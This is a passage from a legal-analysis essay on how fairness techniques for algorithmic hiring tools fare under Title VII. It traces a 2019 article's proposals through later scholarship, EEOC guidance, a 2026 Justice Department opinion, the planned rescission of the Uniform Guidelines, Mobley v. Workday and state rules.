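This condition has a drawback when the groups really differ in something relevant to the job. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 60% of the men but only 40% of the women have done similar work. If experienced applicants score higher, an adversary that labels every high scorer a man will be right 60% of the time. The predictor can prevent this only by giving experience less weight or by offsetting it with something that favors women. Scherer and colleagues concede that independence may reduce accuracy in such cases, but think many employers would accept lower accuracy in return for legal protection.

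A third condition, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), might suit their purpose better. It requires the output to be independent of the trait among people with the same job performance. The tool would have to select the same share of each group's good performers, and the same share of each group's poor performers. A tool could fail this test, whereas no tool could fail the article's benchmark. The test also allows selection rates to differ when performance does, which marginal independence does not. But it depends entirely on fair performance ratings, and their fairness is often in doubt.

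### Forcing the selection rates

Scherer and colleagues call their last technique, constrained optimization, a "treacherous harbor". The developer looks for the most accurate model that also satisfies a rule about selection rates, such as the four-fifths rule:

maximize accuracy, subject to (lowest group's selection rate) ÷ (highest group's selection rate) ≥ 0.8

Scherer, King and Mrkonich would like courts to allow constrained optimization at the design stage, but expect it to meet more resistance than the safe harbors. It makes equal selection rates an explicit goal, while any effect the other techniques have on selection rates is "a beneficial side effect".

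That distinction holds for differential validation, since a tool can be equally accurate for two groups and still select them at very different rates. It is much harder to defend for statistical independence, because marginal independence means equal selection rates at every cutoff, and full independence requires a ratio of 1 where the four-fifths rule requires only 0.8. The penalty in adversarial training also acts as a constraint. A model that achieves the best possible balance of accuracy and independence for a given λ is also the most accurate of all models at least as independent as it is, so a developer could describe it as the result of either a penalty or a constraint.

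A legal line based on purpose is also hard to reconcile with Scherer and colleagues' own discussion of machine intent, where they insist that section 703(a) is about causation and that good intentions do not excuse an employer. Suppose adversarial training reduces the weight of experience because it correlates with being male, and a man loses a job as a result. On their reading of the statute, it should not matter whether the developer was aiming at selection rates or at independence. *Ricci* supports the same conclusion, because the Court looked at what New Haven did and not at its ultimate aim.

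There may still be a practical difference, because the four-fifths constraint puts an explicit number in the code, and a judge worried about quotas will notice it. Yet Salem and colleagues cite a survey of companies that sell hiring assessments, by Raghavan, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy (2020), in which compliance with the four-fifths rule was the only specific claim the vendors made in public. Salem and colleagues object that imposing the ratio in advance ignores how good the candidates are and doesn't correct errors in their scores, so it may set up people from underrepresented groups to fail.

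Scherer, King and Mrkonich propose banding, which treats candidates as tied when their scores are too close to distinguish reliably. If a score can be off by five points, an employer has no good reason to prefer a 90 to an 87. Courts have accepted banding for ordinary tests, and it doesn't require employers to set a target for any group. But an employer still has to choose among the people in a band, and using race to break ties would again raise the problem of disparate treatment.

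### Race-aware design after Ricci

In 2019 Scherer and colleagues knew of only one published case that had applied *Ricci*'s distinction between designing a test and discarding its results, the Second Circuit's *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013). Mark Maraschiello, a white police captain, had become eligible for promotion to inspector through a 2006 exam, but the city replaced the results with those of an updated exam, which he chose not to take. The court ruled for the city even though the city may have partly wanted more racially balanced results. It found that Buffalo objected to the test itself rather than to a particular set of scores. According to ICMA, an association of local government managers, the promotion went to another white officer, who had been second on the old list and came first on the new exam.

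*Maraschiello* is good authority for replacing a flawed tool, even after an employer has used it to assess candidates. It is much weaker authority on how the replacement may use race, because nothing suggests that Buffalo trained or weighted its new exam to bring different groups' scores closer together, as adversarial training would.

Scholars have disagreed about where the legal analysis should start. Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) treats a race-aware fairness constraint as disparate treatment that an employer must justify as voluntary affirmative action. The leading case is *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which an aluminum company reserved half the places in a training program for black workers. The Supreme Court approved the plan because it aimed to break down old patterns of segregation, did not unnecessarily harm white workers and was temporary. An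 employer with a history of excluding black workers might meet those conditions, but a vendor that builds the same correction into every client's model would find it much harder to do so.

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, start from a similar point under the Constitution, which limits government employers. They expect courts to treat many fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action" and to object to any fixed numerical weight for race. They look for a justification in government contracting cases, where, as Stanford HAI explains, courts have long permitted some explicit preferences.

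In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim replies that all three fail to ask first whether being aware of race is discrimination. She argues that it is not always, and so may need no justification. She thinks the *Ricci* decision depended on the firefighters' reliance on a promised exam, and that employers are therefore usually free to change a model for future applicants, even if it is already in use. This would allow more changes than the design-stage rule that Scherer and colleagues propose.

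Kim then separates corrections by how they use race. A developer who finds that supervisors underrated equally productive black employees may drop those ratings, and may collect more data on an underrepresented group or choose a fairer target. Forcing proportional outcomes is probably unlawful. Automated methods that use race during training but not when scoring applicants fall in between. Kim considers their legal status quite uncertain and thinks they become harder to defend the more they appear designed to produce proportional results regardless of anything else. By that standard, marginal independence looks riskier than Scherer and colleagues suggest.

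Kim's most original argument concerns causation. Bent would remove a fairness constraint and rerun the model to identify the people the constraint had harmed. Kim answers that there is no single correct model to compare against. Removing one person from the training data can change another person's result, so a correction only alters each applicant's odds. Courts have held that altered odds are not enough for a claim. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), an appeals court rejected a man's complaint that his employer had advertised a job nationally to attract a diverse pool, because facing more competition is not a legal injury.

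The instability is real but may not protect employers as much as Kim hopes. A plaintiff's expert could train the model 100 times with the correction and 100 times without it. If the plaintiff were selected in 70 of the uncorrected runs and only 20 of the corrected ones, a court would probably see a causal link. The analogy with recruitment is also imperfect. Advertising more widely leaves the employer's assessment of each applicant unchanged, while adversarial training changes how much an applicant's qualifications count.

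Later Supreme Court decisions have made explicit use of race harder to defend. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court struck down race-conscious admissions at two universities. It reasoned that when places are limited, an advantage for some applicants must come at the expense of others, which is also true of jobs. The decision did not concern Title VII or overrule *Weber*, but Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a concurrence that Title VII bans discrimination in much the same terms as the statute that covers universities. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held unanimously that members of majority groups do not need extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim. A white or male applicant who challenges a corrected model therefore faces the same standard of proof as anyone else.

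Neither decision prevents an employer from replacing a biased target or dropping unreliable ratings. In 2024, the Supreme Court declined to review *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, in which an appeals court upheld a selective high school's new admissions policy. The school adopted the policy partly to increase diversity, but the people applying it did not know applicants' race. A denial of review sets no precedent, and the case concerned the Constitution, not Title VII. Still, the appeals court's decision gives more support to an employer who changes what a model measures than to one who trains the model until the groups' scores match.

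## How the article has been used since 2019

The best-documented use of the article is Scherer's own. By January 2023, Scherer had moved from Littler Mendelson to the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that advocates for civil rights in digital technology. When the EEOC held a hearing on automated hiring that month, Scherer (2023) cited the article in *Confronting the Threat of Employment Discrimination in the Algorithmic Age* to support stricter rules on the tools that Scherer, King and Mrkonich had hoped employers would adopt.

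### Scherer's testimony

Scherer made two complaints about the tools then on the market. Some rated candidates on abstract qualities such as "empathy" or "influence", although the Supreme Court had held in *Griggs* that a test must measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract. Others used predictors selected by correlation alone. Scherer relied on the article for the second complaint and quoted its software engineer example at length.

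The testimony also describes construct deficiency, the reverse of construct-irrelevant variance, in which a tool misses part of what the job requires. A résumé scanner trained on thousands of successful marketing specialists might still reveal little about their interpersonal skills, because résumés don't reliably show them. Almost every test has this flaw. A typing test misses most of a secretary's job and can still be worth giving. Scherer's objection is strongest when an employer bases the whole decision on the score.

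Scherer asked the EEOC to issue guidance that correlation alone does not make a tool job related. The employer would also need evidence or an explanation of why the measured attributes should predict someone's ability to do the essential functions of the job. This standard is stricter than the article's five requirements, under which an employer had to show a correlation with properly chosen criteria and make reasonable efforts to exclude irrelevant factors that correlate with protected status.

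The manga site from King and Mrkonich's 2016 article shows the difference. Suppose a model for selecting programmers has a disparate impact on women for some other reason, and men and women are equally likely to enjoy the site. Under the 2019 article's approach, the employer could keep the site as a predictor. Under the rule in the testimony, the employer would have to explain what manga has to do with programming. There may be no such explanation for a neural network that combines thousands of attributes, so a strict version of the rule would make many of these networks indefensible once they had a disparate impact. A strict version would also go beyond the Uniform Guidelines, which accept a significant correlation with important elements of the work.

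The article and the testimony also differ on whether algorithms are likely to help. Scherer, King and Mrkonich started from the premise that hiring algorithms could make workforces more diverse. In 2023 Scherer told the EEOC that some vendors were seeking weaker rules, arguing that their tools were less biased than older methods, and he called the case for those changes "generally incomplete at best". Three people wrote the article, so the difference doesn't prove that Scherer's view had changed.

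### The Civil Rights Standards

Scherer recommended that the EEOC draw on the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022). CDT wrote them as model rules for legislators, agencies and employers, together with the American Association of People with Disabilities, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the National Women's Law Center and Upturn. The rules would cover any largely automatic or formulaic assessment, including a multiple-choice test on paper, that a vendor sells or that an employer uses on at least 100 workers a year.

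Parts of the Standards are close to the article. They define an adverse impact as a "substantial difference" in scores or selection rates, without a fixed percentage or significance test. This resembles the article's reasonableness standard and has the same weakness, since a judge would have to decide whether the gap in *Jones v. City of Boston* was substantial. The organizations also share the article's concern with job functions and its distrust of blind correlation. Their example is a résumé screener that identified being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as the two factors most indicative of good performance.

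The Center for Democracy & Technology and its partners are stricter than the article about which job functions count. Under the article's proposal, an employer could rank candidates on functions that are important but not essential, and judges would largely defer to the employer's choice. The Center and its partners would limit tools to essential functions and require objective evidence of what those are, such as how much time workers spend on a task or what happens if nobody does it.

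The largest difference concerns less discriminatory alternatives. Under the article's proposal, an employer would be liable for past use of a valid tool only if it had "considered and rejected" a better method. Under the Standards, the employer must choose the least discriminatory valid method, and failing to do so is itself unlawful. An independent auditor looks for alternatives before the employer first uses the tool and at least once a year afterward. This addresses the main problem with the article's test, which is that an employer could benefit from not looking for alternatives.

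But the duty as worded may be impossible to meet, because it is hard to find the *least* discriminatory model. An auditor could report that 60 retrained models had brought little improvement, but could not rule out that a better model exists. The duty would be workable if regulators read it as requiring a reasonable search.

The audits would also be expensive, because the auditor has to assess validity separately for each position. The 156 pymetrics clients that Bommasani and colleagues studied averaged about 11 positions each, so a typical client could need about 11 assessments a year. Many employers would probably drop the tool, at least for jobs they seldom fill.

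The Standards handle vendors better than the article does. They treat vendors as employment agencies and make each vendor and employer involved in a discriminatory tool liable for the full damages. They also require employers to keep the data and code for at least five years, and longer if the tool is still in use. A plaintiff could then find out whether someone had trained a fairer model and discarded it.

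### Other citations

Outside Scherer's own work, the article has few confirmed citations, and most of them concern particular passages. Hays and colleagues, for example, cite the passage that raises doubts about an open-ended search for better models. The Oregon State Bar reprinted the article in its 2023 course materials, which made it available to practicing lawyers, but the reprint doesn't show that any of them relied on it.

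No court appears to have cited the article, but judges have had few chances to rule on whether a hiring algorithm is job related. So no judge appears to have adopted or rejected the reasonableness test, the five requirements or either safe harbor. The Justice Department also did not cite the article when it set out its view of disparate impact in 2026.

### What the EEOC did

Scherer, King and Mrkonich had wanted agencies as well as courts to clarify the law. The EEOC first addressed hiring algorithms in a 2022 document on disability, which suggested that employers measure necessary abilities directly instead of through characteristics that correlate with them. Scherer welcomed this suggestion. The document also recommended that tools measure only abilities truly necessary for the job, and Scherer asked the commissioners to make that recommendation a rule and enforce it.

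In May 2023 the EEOC published technical assistance on algorithms and Title VII. The agency explained that the four-fifths rule applies to algorithms as a rule of thumb, and that an employer may be responsible for a tool a vendor designed. It also warned that smaller differences in selection rates may indicate adverse impact when an employer makes many selections. The article had called for nearly the opposite, a way to disregard trivial differences that are statistically significant only because the numbers are large.

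The EEOC's position on less discriminatory alternatives was closer to the article's. It warned that an employer might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm that the employer had considered during development. This largely matches "considered and rejected", but the EEOC gave it as an example of possible liability, not as the limit. The EEOC expressly left validation and disparate treatment out of the document, so employers got no guidance from it on job analysis or the safe harbors.

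The EEOC removed the document from its website in January 2025, soon after the change of administration. In April, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. According to the Justice Department, the order's objection was that disparate impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. That describes the statute poorly, since an employer can defend any disparity by showing that the practice is job related, though it is fairer as a description of the position of an employer who has no validation study and can't afford one.

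### The Justice Department's opinion

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. On June 9 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were not.

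The argument starts from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*. Nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, so an employer liable for disparities has a reason to watch the racial results and adjust its practices to change them. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the office reasons that the government may not pressure private employers into doing so either. To keep the statute constitutional, the office would treat disparate impact only as a way to detect practices likely to involve intentional discrimination. It bases this approach on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act similarly.

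Under this reading the validation stage nearly disappears. The office presumes that selection procedures are job related, and an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The company in the software engineer example could probably meet this standard by explaining that it wanted people who resembled its best engineers. It would not need to do a job analysis or try to remove irrelevant traits.

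This is difficult to reconcile with *Griggs*. The office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high school diplomas, much like the requirements that Duke Power failed to justify. The office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, where jobs had been rigidly segregated. That is a reasonable account of the facts, but the Supreme Court's ruling did not depend on intent. The statute also requires the employer to "demonstrate" job relatedness, which is an odd way to express a presumption in the employer's favor.

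The office is also stricter than the article on alternatives. Scherer, King and Mrkonich would accept some loss of accuracy for a large improvement in a group's selection rate. The office would require the alternative to be equally effective, including in cost, and the plaintiff would lose if either point were reasonably debatable. It cites *Wards Cove* for this requirement, although the 1991 Act restored the earlier law on alternatives. The phrase "equally effective" comes from an opinion written a year before *Wards Cove*, in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), but only four justices joined that part.

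Plaintiffs might still be able to meet this test when they challenge algorithms. Someone who challenges a written exam will seldom find a substitute that is exactly as good and costs no more, but retraining a neural network may produce one cheaply. The employer would answer that the new model might do worse on future applicants, and under the office's standard a reasonable doubt about that would be enough to reject it.

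The opinion is more damaging to the safe harbors. The office treats even a race-neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and it rejects workplace diversity as a business justification. Statistical independence would be hard to defend under this view because it is designed to make selection rates equal. Differential validation would be easier to defend because it aims for equal accuracy. The office does not discuss the *Ricci* passage on test design, which is the basis for much of Scherer, King and Mrkonich's argument for the safe harbors.

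The office does agree with the article that the Uniform Guidelines discourage employers from trying new methods. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a criterion-related study alone. But the article proposes a simpler form of validation that still centers on a serious study of the job, and the office would make such a study unnecessary in most cases.

An opinion of this kind guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that disparate impact remains a valid claim unless Congress amends Title VII or the Supreme Court overrules its earlier decisions.

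### The proposed end of the Uniform Guidelines

The EEOC announced in July 2026 that it planned to rescind the Uniform Guidelines through two rules. The first would withdraw the interpretive part, which tells employers how to measure adverse impact and validate a tool. The EEOC projected final action on this rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The second, which must first go through public comment, would end the duty to keep validation records and data on applicants' race and sex.

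Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) points out that the agenda does not explain why the two parts are on different tracks. The likely reason is that Title VII lets the agency make binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, a limit the EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan. The validation rules were never binding regulations, so the agency can probably withdraw them without asking for comments.

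By October the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission of the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the Guidelines formally remain in force at the EEOC. OPM, the federal personnel office, removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still base their hiring methods on a sound job analysis, the part of validation that the article treats as most important.

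The EEOC cannot create a safe harbor by binding regulation, but Title VII protects an employer who relies in good faith on the agency's formal written interpretation, even if the agency later withdraws it. A formal opinion approving differential validation would therefore have protected employers who relied on it in good faith from Title VII claims. The EEOC never issued one, and its 2023 technical assistance was too informal to provide this protection.

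Withdrawing the Guidelines will not remove the uncertainty that Scherer, King and Mrkonich complained about. Employers will still have to prove that a tool with a disparate impact is job related, but they will have no official method for doing so. The National Law Review considers it an open question whether courts will keep using the old validation principles. I suspect many will, since the principles also appear in decades of case law and judges will need some way to tell a good study from a bad one.

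The recordkeeping rule may matter more for algorithms. According to Seyfarth, the Guidelines' recordkeeping duties and the EEOC's annual workforce reports have been employers' legal basis for collecting data on race and sex, and the EEOC plans to end both. Without such data, an employer can't check a tool for disparate impact, test whether it works equally well for each group or train an adversary to remove information about race. Both of the article's safe harbors depend on these records, and employers may soon have less reason to keep them.

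### Workday and the states

Private lawsuits matter more as federal enforcement recedes. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and been rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

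The article's framework does not cover cases where only the vendor considered a fairer model. The agency theory could fill that gap, because a plaintiff who can sue the vendor can also demand its development records. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. That claim arises under a separate statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its opinion. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools were job related, so the case has not yet tested the article's approach to validation.

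Some states have also written their own rules. California's regulations on automated hiring, in effect since October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims against employers. Unlike the article's test, this gives employers a reason to look for problems and fix them. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using artificial intelligence in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. The zip code ban covers one easy case of redundant encoding but not the harder ones, where no single attribute reveals race.

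New York City requires an independent audit of certain automated hiring tools every year, as the Civil Rights Standards would, and has enforced the requirement since July 2023. But the auditors only have to compare selection or scoring rates by race and sex. They don't have to examine validity, so an employer can meet the requirement with a tool that doesn't predict job performance.
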